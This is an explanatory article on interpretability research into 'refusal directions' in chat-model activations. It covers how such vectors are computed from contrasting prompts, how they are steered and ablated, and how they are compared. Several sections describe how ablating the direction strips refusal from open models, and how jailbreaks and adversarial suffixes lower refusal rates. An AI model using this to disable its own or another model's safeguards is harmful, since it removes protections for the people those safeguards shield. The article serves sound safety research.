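# Refusal and jailbreak behaviour as single directions in transformer activations

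## Refusal, jailbreaks and the geometry of activations

A refusal direction is a vector, computed from a chat model's internal state, that tracks or controls whether the model refuses a request. The best-known paper on the subject, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), reported one such vector in each of 13 open chat models. Removing the vector from a model's internal state made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector made the model refuse harmless ones. This research is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It matters for AI safety because refusal is one of the main safeguards that developers train into chat models. Researchers have also computed vectors for jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

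### How a chat model refuses

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, after which it can only continue documents. They then train it further to follow instructions and to decline to help cause harm. A refusal is ordinary output, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It appears because training raised the probability of those words after certain requests, not because the model has a separate refusal module.

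Most of that effect occurs at the very start of the reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites a comparison by Qi and colleagues, who found that models with and without safety training differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to the first few tokens. The difference drops sharply after that. Once a reply has opened with an apology, the rest of the refusal tends to follow.

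Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimates one direction for safety refusals and another for refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, strongly in a Llama model and only slightly in a Gemma model. Most of the literature concerns safety refusals.

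People write some jailbreaks by hand, wrapping the request in a role-play or a persuasive story. Others are found by automated search, such as an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that defeats refusal when added after the request and is usually gibberish to a human reader. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested one of each on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The model rejected 99% of plain harmful instructions, 65% with the handwritten jailbreak and 16% with the suffix. Every prompt still contained the full harmful instruction, so the drop in refusals must come from how the model processed it.

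### The residual stream

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed entry from a lookup table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks: attention, and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The layer then makes two updates:

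$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention block takes the vectors of token $i$ and of all earlier tokens, so it can carry information forward from one token to another. The MLP works on one token at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each token's vector into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (The equations leave out some details, mainly a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

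A transformer's residual stream is a running sum, a vector to which each block adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Blocks "read" from the stream through a linear map and "write" to it by addition, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

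The residual stream has no privileged basis, a point made in the same work. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would produce a model that behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect the 1,207th number in the list to mean anything by itself. It is more natural to study directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A single prompt produces thousands of activations, so researchers looking for refusal have to choose which layers and token positions to examine.

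### The chat template and the tokens after the request

Before a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. A typical template has a marker that opens the user's turn, one after the request that closes it, and one that opens the assistant's turn, where the model's reply starts. All the later stages of training rely on this format, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, though the markers differ between model families. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens after the request the post-instruction tokens, and they take their activations from them.

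Activations at the post-instruction tokens are useful for several reasons. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a token after the request can reflect all of it, unlike a token halfway through. The post-instruction tokens are also the same in every prompt, so if the activation at one of them differs between a harmful and a harmless request, the difference must have come from the request through attention. The last of these tokens also yields the probabilities for the first word of the reply, where safety training has its largest effect.

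The best position within the region is less settled. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B but the fifth token from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) distinguishes the final token of the message from the end-of-turn marker right after it.

In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refusal depends on that written reasoning as well as on the activations just before the reply begins. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that changing the activations had less effect on refusal when the written reasoning stayed fixed, and that a compliant chain of thought had its own effect after the intervention ended.

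### Projection and cosine similarity

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: $a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots$ The length of a vector is $\|a\| = \sqrt{a \cdot a}$. Dividing a vector $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = r/\|r\|$, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. The projection of an activation $x$ onto that direction is $\hat{r} \cdot x$. It measures how far $x$ extends along $r$, and it is negative if $x$ points the other way. Cosine similarity divides out the length of the activation as well:

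$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\|x\|\,\|r\|}$$

It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction).

In a residual stream with only two numbers per token, suppose an activation is $x = (4, 3)$ and a vector is $r = (3, 4)$. Both have length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection of $x$ onto $\hat{r}$ is 4.8, and the cosine between them is 0.96. If $x$ doubled in length, the projection would double but the cosine would stay at 0.96. This matters because residual stream vectors generally get much longer from layer to layer, so a projection that is large in an early layer may be trivial in a late one.

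Cosines also behave unintuitively in high dimensions. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 between two separately computed directions looks close to a right angle, yet it is far more than chance would give. (Real activations are not random and tend to share common components, so chance is not always a fair baseline.)

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues computed a refusal vector and measured its cosine similarity with the activation at each token of a reply in which Llama 2 declined to help hack a friend's account. The similarity was positive for phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative for phrases that named the hacking.

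### Adding a direction and removing it

Researchers test directions by changing activations while the model runs. Activation addition, also called steering, adds a multiple of a vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

$\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value subtracts the vector instead of adding it. With $\alpha = 1$ the toy activation becomes $(7, 7)$ and its projection rises from 4.8 to 9.8. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at one layer and at every token position, while Panickssery and colleagues add it only at positions after the user's prompt. For a given $\alpha$, addition changes the projection by the same amount whatever its starting value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine how strongly the model ends up showing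 it.

Directional ablation subtracts the component of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Ablation changes the toy activation to $(1.12, -0.84)$. Its projection onto $\hat{r}$ is now zero, and its component orthogonal to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged. The method has no strength parameter and does not depend on the length of $r$. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and position, after both attention and the MLP, since otherwise a later block could add the direction back. Setting the projection to zero is still a choice, and the average projection of harmless prompts may be far from zero. In that case, ablation does not make a harmful prompt's activation look like that of a harmless one.

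### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a single vector to capture something like refusal is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum $f_1W_1 + f_2W_2 + \dots$, where each $W$ is the direction for one feature and each $f$ is how strongly that feature is present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are almost at right angles, but the features then interfere with each other, so removing a single direction will usually disturb others a little.

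Support for the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, on which all features are linear, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form looks false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle, while hardly anything could refute the weak form. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim becomes testable only once it specifies a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when labelling pieces as black or white, but 99% when labelling them as "mine" or "yours".

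The claim that a named set of models represents refusal as a single direction is a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because it concerns one feature rather than all features. Evidence that models represent weekdays in a circle therefore does not count against it, and linear directions for gender or sentiment do little to support it. Testing the claim requires experiments on refusal itself.

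### Three meanings of "refusal is a direction"

The phrase can stand for any of these claims:

1. Refusal can be read off a direction: the projection of an activation predicts whether the model will refuse.
2. Adding the direction is enough to cause refusal, even on a harmless request.
3. Removing the direction stops refusal, even on a harmful request.

Different claims about a direction need different evidence. Zou and colleagues describe four increasingly demanding kinds of test. Correlation tests show only that a direction predicts a behaviour. Manipulation tests stimulate or suppress the direction and compare the result with a baseline. Termination tests remove the direction and check whether the behaviour is lost. Recovery tests remove the whole concept, restore only the identified direction, and check whether the behaviour comes back.

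A direction can separate harmful instructions from harmless ones without explaining why a model refuses. Zou and colleagues found a direction in Vicuna-13B that did this with over 90% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed above 90% under the jailbreaks described earlier, including the suffix that got past refusal most of the time.

Successful steering can also mislead, because an intervention can change a behaviour without capturing what normally produces it. In another experiment, the same researchers added a vector for happiness to Llama-2-Chat-13B, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. This does not mean that refusal in this model is simply unhappiness.

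A badly damaged model also stops refusing, so a loss of refusal after ablation does not by itself show that the ablated direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds conditions to its definition of a refusal direction. The probability of refusal should rise steadily with $\alpha$, and ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

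### From steering vectors to a refusal direction

Researchers developed these methods within about a year. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered GPT-2 with the difference between its activations on two prompts. In October of that year, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering and divided it into reading concepts from activations and controlling behaviour through them. They derived their harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions.

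Panickssery and colleagues followed in December with contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of paired examples to reduce noise. (Some papers cite the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for its opposite. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, for which the results were mixed. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78, which rose to 0.86 when they added the vector and fell to 0.56 when they subtracted it. In free-form replies from the 7B model, the refusal rating was almost the same with the vector added (4.62 out of 10) as with it subtracted (4.60).

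Arditi and colleagues, including Panickssery, derived their vector from whole harmful and harmless requests instead of answer letters, and got large effects on free-form replies. They call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", meaning that removing it prevents refusal and adding it causes refusal. They use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does, and say it might represent harm, danger or something without a simple name.

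### Measuring refusal

The measure that takes the least compute is a refusal score based on phrase matching. A program searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the reply as a refusal if it finds one. This method misses refusals that are worded unusually and counts gibberish as compliance.

Arditi and colleagues therefore add a safety score, the share of replies that a second model, Llama Guard 2, classifies as safe. A model that produces nonsense has a low refusal score and a high safety score, so only a fall in both suggests that it has begun to give harmful answers.

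Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, according to a judge that is usually another language model. Arditi and colleagues measure it with the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and Wollschläger and colleagues measure it with StrongREJECT. Because the judges differ, small differences between rates from different papers may be due more to the judge than to the model.

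Over-refusal is the refusal of benign requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. When Zou and colleagues added their harmfulness vector to Vicuna-13B, the model rejected 81% of harmful instructions under the adversarial suffix, up from 16%, but on ordinary prompts it followed 86% of benign instructions, down from 94%.

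## Computing a direction from contrasting prompts

Researchers compute most published refusal directions by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. They call the result a mean-difference or difference-in-means direction. Computing it requires only prompts and access to the model's activations, not training or example replies. Choosing the prompts is the hard part, because the vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to refusal.

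### The mean-difference method

Arditi and colleagues start with 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. The harmful ones are a random sample from three safety datasets (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023), and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They use another 32 prompts per class for validation, with the harmful ones taken from HarmBench. No prompt appears in more than one set. They filter the validation and test sets by dropping harmful prompts that the model would probably answer and harmless prompts that it would probably refuse. To save time, they estimate how likely the model is to refuse from the probability that its reply opens with a token typical of refusals, such as "I".

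They then put each training prompt into the chat template and run it through the model once, without generating a reply. That one forward pass yields the activation $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ of prompt $t$ at every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$. For each combination of layer and position, they compute two averages and subtract one from the other:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

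$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens. Running 256 forward passes therefore gives 160 candidate vectors, one for each layer and token position. One of them is then chosen using a separate test on the validation prompts.

The method has changed little since 2024. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction, at the last token only, with 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts. It also divides $r$ by its length, which is the distance between the two class averages, so that distance is lost.

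### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers per token, and each class had two prompts. The harmful prompts give the activations $(5, 5, 1)$ and $(3, 7, 3)$, and the harmless ones give $(0, 3, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 3)$. Then:

$$\mu = (4, 6, 2), \qquad \nu = (1, 2, 2), \qquad r = \mu - \nu = (3, 4, 0)$$

The length of $r$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the unit vector is $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The harmful average projects to $0.6 \cdot 4 + 0.8 \cdot 6 = 7.2$ and the harmless average to $2.2$. The projections differ by 5, which is the length of $r$.

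The third number varies between prompts, but by the same amount in both classes, so it cancels. The harmful prompts project to 7.0 and 7.4 and the harmless prompts to 2.4 and 2.0, so any threshold between 2.4 and 7.0 separates the classes.

Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives the harmful average, whereas ablating $\hat{r}$ moves both averages to the same new point, $(-0.32, 0.24, 2)$.

### What the contrast decides

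Subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's removes what the two sets have in common on average and keeps the rest. The standard contrast is between harmful prompts that a model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers. These differ in at least two ways, the content of the request and whether the model refuses it, and the subtraction cannot separate the two.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Gemma 2 9B. They sorted prompts into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it, then computed the differences between the groups' mean activations. Subtracting the mean for answered harmful requests from the mean for refused ones should hold harm roughly constant and leave refusal. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity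 of only 0.47 with the standard direction. The same subtraction for harmless requests gave a direction almost at right angles to the standard one, with a cosine similarity of 0.10.

If all three contrasts measured the same refusal axis, these numbers should be close to 1. Repeated estimates of the harmless-only direction agreed with each other fairly well (0.77), so noise does not explain the gap. The harmless-only direction also depends heavily on the dataset. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones, it had a cosine of about 0.53 with the standard direction and 0.15 with harmless-only directions from the larger pool. The XSTest estimate rests on 23 refused prompts, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the harmless requests that the model refuses do not seem to form one uniform class.

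Some researchers label prompts from the start by whether the model refuses them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset and subtracts the average activation on accepted prompts from the average on refused ones. The refused prompts are probably more harmful, so the resulting vector still reflects the prompts' content as well as refusal.

A stricter design compares each prompt with a rewrite that keeps most of the wording. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, gives every harmful item five "twins" and subtracts the twins' average from the item. One might expect such pairing to produce a different kind of vector, but the arithmetic is the same. For pairs $(a_j, b_j)$,

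$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (a_j - b_j) = \bar{a} - \bar{b}$$

so the average of the paired differences is just the difference of the averages. In that study the two estimates coincided in practice too. What pairing changes is the content of the two sets: anything that an item shares with its twins now cancels.

Harmless prompts can also match the harmful ones too closely. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones failed as a contrast set. A plausible reason is that the model's representations of harmfulness and topic overlap, so subtracting the topic also removes part of the harmfulness.

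### How topic, phrasing and format leak in

The standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harmfulness. In the samples that Arditi and colleagues print, the harmful prompts concern break-ins, malware and phishing, and many ask for a guide or a tutorial. The harmless ones concern grammar, sleep and the benefits of college. A vector that separates these sets could partly reflect crime as a subject, or the phrasing of a request for instructions.

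In the toy example, suppose the third number represents "asks for a tutorial", and the harmful prompts ask for tutorials more often, which raises their average third number by 2. The harmful average becomes $(4, 6, 4)$ and the difference becomes $(3, 4, 2)$. The new difference has a cosine of 0.93 with the original and still separates the classes perfectly. But adding it to an activation also pushes towards "asks for a tutorial", and ablating it removes part of that feature. More prompts from the same sources would not help, because they would have the same imbalance.

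The vector may contain more than refusal, which could explain why removing it affects other tasks. In all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied, removing the direction lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. They point out that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which a cautious model might well refuse to repeat. The drop could therefore come from losing refusal itself or from losing something else in the vector.

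Prompt format can also matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* asks the same questions about hazardous knowledge with and without multiple-choice options. In Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a cosine of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. (The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.) The model almost never refuses the multiple-choice form, so the lower cosine reflects its behaviour and isn't simply contamination from the format. But a contrast with more multiple-choice items on one side would still confound format with content.

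*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests whether shared wording explains why its two refusal directions resemble each other. It uses 213 matched sets of four prompts: one that should trigger a knowledge refusal, one that should trigger a safety refusal, and a control for each. If common templates explained the resemblance, the two refusal prompts should be at least as similar as the two controls, but the refusal prompts were less similar at every layer.

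### How many prompts are enough

Averaging reduces noise. If the differences between individual prompts are independent, the squared length of the noise in $r$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts per class. In high dimensions the noise is nearly at right angles to the true vector, so the cosine between an estimate and the true vector is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c/n}}$$

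for some constant $c$ that depends on the model and the prompts.

Joad and colleagues measured this by computing a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones, then comparing it with directions from 100 samples of 32 prompts per class. The average cosine with the reference was 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90. Putting 0.96 into the formula gives $c \approx 2.7$, which predicts a cosine of about 0.99 for the 128 prompts that Arditi and colleagues used and about 0.86 for 8 prompts. When Joad and colleagues repeated their steering experiments with up to 128 harmful prompts instead of 32, refusal rates changed by at most four percentage points.

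Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem when the prompts come from one source. Changing the source changes the direction more. A direction computed from all the labelled XSTest prompts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.70 with directions computed from the large training pool.

Ablation also seems more sensitive than steering to the choice of prompts used to compute the direction. Joad and colleagues drew 33 harmful prompts, three from each of 11 categories of refusal, five times with different random seeds. Ablation removed between 17% and 64% of refusals in Qwen-7B, depending on the seed. Small samples from mixed sources can evidently produce vectors that look like reasonable estimates but behave very differently from one another.

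### Principal components

Arditi and colleagues call their extraction method "likely not optimal" and present the result as an existence proof. One of the older alternatives is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To apply it to refusal, researchers usually pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, subtract the harmless prompt's activation from the harmful prompt's, and take the top component of the differences. Zou and colleagues used this approach for their harmfulness direction.

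The top principal component of the paired differences may not resemble the mean difference if the average is subtracted first. In the toy example, pairing the prompts in order gives the differences $(5, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 6, 0)$, whose average is $(3, 4, 0)$, as before. The top component of the raw differences is about $(0.55, 0.84, 0)$, nearly identical to $\hat{r}$. But standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which here is the mean difference itself, leaving $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(-2, 2, 0)$. The top component is then about $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$, almost at right angles to $\hat{r}$. It describes how the pairs differ from each other rather than how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to use the labels to decide which end means "harmful".

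*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) shows that in real models, too, the largest component in a set of activations may not be the one a researcher is looking for. It extracts the top singular vector of the activation shifts caused by safety training, which is the direction that accounts for the largest share of their total size. This vector had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the mean-difference refusal direction, because it mostly reflected a shift common to all prompts, harmful or not. Subtracting the common shift raised the cosine to 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Gemma-2-9B, but only to 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

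### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier, or probe, gives each activation a score $w \cdot x + b$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the score separates the classes as well as possible, and $w$ then serves as the direction. Unlike the mean difference, a classifier takes into account how much activations vary within each class. In linear discriminant analysis, a classical version, this is explicit:

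$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \nu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of the mean difference that lie along noisy directions and enlarges the parts along quiet ones.

In the toy example, the first two numbers add up to 10 for both harmful prompts and to 3 for both harmless ones. The direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ therefore separates the classes with no spread within either class, so a classifier would use it rather than $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The cosine between the two directions is 0.99, but the angle between them can be much larger with thousands of dimensions and very unequal variances.

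*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes, citing Winninger and colleagues, that a classifier's direction is often more precise than the mean difference. That makes sense for detection, but it is less clearly an advantage for intervention, because a classifier may give no weight to a noisy direction that the model uses, or give weight to a low-noise one that the model doesn't use.

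A single classifier also uses only some of the information that distinguishes the contrasting prompts, so another classifier can still separate them after the first one's direction is removed from the activations. *Compositional Unalignment* includes a method that repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction.

### Averaged sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features, or latents, out of many thousands. Each latent has its own direction in the residual stream. Joad and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to assemble a refusal direction from such parts. For every latent, they compared how often it was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. They kept the ten latents with the largest gap and averaged their directions:

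$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} d_k$$

They chose ten after trying every number from 1 to 15. Fewer latents gave unstable results, and more brought in noise.

This method lets researchers inspect the latents that make up the direction. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each latent based on the prompts that activated it most, and found some latents for harmful content and others for requests beyond the model's abilities. But the labels depended on the dataset, and the same latent could appear to detect malware requests in one and requests to translate an attached file in another. The method also needs an autoencoder for the exact model under study, and Joad and colleagues found none for Qwen-7B-Chat.

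### Refusal Direction Optimization

All the methods so far look only at activations and never check what the vector does. Refusal Direction Optimization, which Wollschläger and colleagues introduced, starts from the desired effects instead. It begins with a random vector, keeps the model's weights fixed, and uses gradient descent to change the vector until interventions with it have the right results. Three losses encode the researchers' definition of a refusal direction:

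- The ablation loss is low if the model answers harmful prompts when the direction is absent.
- The addition loss is low if the model refuses harmless prompts when the direction is added.
- The retain loss is low if ablation leaves the model's output on harmless prompts unchanged. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

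The total is a weighted sum, with default weights of 1, 0.2 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first two losses need target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues generate by intervening with the mean-difference direction. The new method therefore learns to reproduce the behaviour that the mean difference causes, with fewer side effects. It also needs more data (1,184 training prompts per class) and far more computation.

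Ablating the mean difference and ablating the optimised direction produced similar attack success rates across seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, ablating the optimised direction reduced TruthfulQA accuracy less. The loss was 40% smaller on average, ranging from about 10% smaller in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% smaller in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 55.8% without intervention, 47.8% after ablating the mean difference and 51.4% after ablating the optimised direction.

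Results on other benchmarks mostly show the same pattern, but the effects there were small to begin with. Exceptions include Gemma 2 2B, where the optimised direction changed the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 for the mean difference.

The 40% figure is evidence of leakage. If a different vector can remove refusal equally well and do less damage on TruthfulQA, then at least some of the original damage came from other things in the mean-difference vector rather than from removing refusal itself.

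Wollschläger and colleagues also varied the weights of the losses. In Llama 3 8B, they optimised one direction only to cause refusal when added. Ablating that direction often failed to prevent refusal, and the attack success rate was about 20%, compared with over 80% when both losses had substantial weight.

### How closely the estimates agree

The cosines below come from different models, layers and contrast sets, so they give only a rough idea of how much the choice of estimator matters.

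| Comparison | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from 32 prompts per class, and from thousands | 0.96 | Joad and colleagues |
| Mean difference, and a weighted sum of refusal latents | 0.85–0.97 | Joad and colleagues |
| Mean difference, and top component of training shifts (common shift removed) | 0.50–0.86 | *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* |

A classifier's direction can be further from the mean difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts refusals with wrong answers, and the mean difference between them had a cosine of 0.46 with the direction of a classifier for the same two classes. That is far above chance, but the directions still differ. The classifier's direction had a cosine of just 0.25 with the direction of one sparse autoencoder latent, but steering with either produced indistinguishable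 behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find a working refusal direction exactly at right angles to the mean difference, so there may be several refusal directions or a whole cone of them.

Low cosines can exaggerate disagreement. If two classifiers differ only along directions in which activations hardly vary, they will score every prompt almost identically despite a modest cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

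$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

Comparing a classifier in this way with a reference classifier trained on new data predicts almost perfectly how well the first classifier will separate the classes in that data. This measure is better for directions used as detectors. It is less informative for interventions, because adding a vector can push activations into regions where no data lie.

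### What Belrose's argument proves

Most researchers still use the simplest estimator, even though other estimators give different directions. They do so partly for convenience, but there is also a theoretical reason, which Nora Belrose set out in *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal*, a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI.

Suppose the model reads some concept from its activations with a linear function, $\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$. Researchers do not know $\beta$. They have only labelled prompts, and the labels may be noisy or may describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. Belrose makes the weak assumption that $\eta$ predicts the labels better than a constant guess would, and calls such a function admissible.

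Every admissible $\beta$ has a positive dot product with the mean difference $r$. If $\beta \cdot r$ were zero or negative, the average score on the positive class would be no higher than on the negative class. Such a predictor cannot beat a constant under the usual loss functions, which are convex and give lower loss to scores on the correct side. Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot r > 0$ becomes admissible after suitable rescaling and shifting. So the labels determine only which half of the space $\beta$ points into.

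Adding a vector $a u$ to the activation, with $u$ of length 1 and $a$ positive, changes the model's reading by $a(\beta \cdot u)$. This change is positive for every admissible $\beta$ if $u$ points along $r$, but for any other $u$, some admissible $\beta$ makes it negative. The mean difference $r$ is therefore the only direction guaranteed to increase the model's reading.

In the toy example, suppose the model uses $\beta = (-4, 3.5, 0)$. The dot product of $\beta$ with the mean difference $r = (3, 4, 0)$ is 2, so adding $r$ raises the reading. Its dot product with the classifier's direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ is about −0.35, so adding that direction lowers the reading, even though that direction separates the prompts better than $r$ does.

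Belrose and colleagues had already shown that removing the difference between the class means is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a two-way label. This is why ablating $\hat{r}$ earlier moved both class means to the same point, and why one round is enough, whereas classifier-based removal needs several. A later EleutherAI post extends the optimality argument from additive edits to erasure.

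The proof assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, which refusal experiments are partly meant to test. It guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, and it doesn't cover side effects. It is also a worst-case result that assumes we know nothing about $\beta$ beyond the labels. Refusal Direction Optimization tests vectors on the model itself, so it can do better without contradicting the theorem.

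The same theorem also explains the leakage, because it applies to every linear feature that predicts the labels better than chance. When the contrasting prompts come from AdvBench and Alpaca, those features include whether the topic is crime and whether the prompt requests a tutorial. Adding the mean difference is guaranteed to increase all of them.

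## Normalising directions at each layer

The length of a mean-difference vector depends on the layer it comes from. In the toy example, $\|r\|$ is 5 because the harmful and harmless averages lie 5 apart. At a later layer, the averages for the same prompts might lie 50 apart because every activation there is ten times longer. Researchers therefore rescale vectors before comparing layers or models, and the result of a steering experiment can depend on how they rescale them.

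Joad and colleagues scaled their refusal directions to length 1 and searched a small grid of steering strengths for the lowest one that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of benign prompts under a threshold. They chose 100 for Gemma-2-9B (at layer 20), 15 for Qwen-7B (layer 14) and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B (layer 16). Most of the gap between Gemma and Llama probably comes from the units, so it doesn't show that refusal is 40 times harder to cause in Gemma.

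### Why activation lengths differ

The residual stream is a running sum, so its length tends to grow. Suppose each block adds a vector of length 1 and these vectors are independent, which makes them nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Their squared lengths then add, so after $L$ blocks the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this and adds that a later block must write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to have much influence, so later outputs grow too. Blocks can also write along directions that the stream already contains. Each block then multiplies the stream's length by some factor, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that these factors compound into exponential growth.

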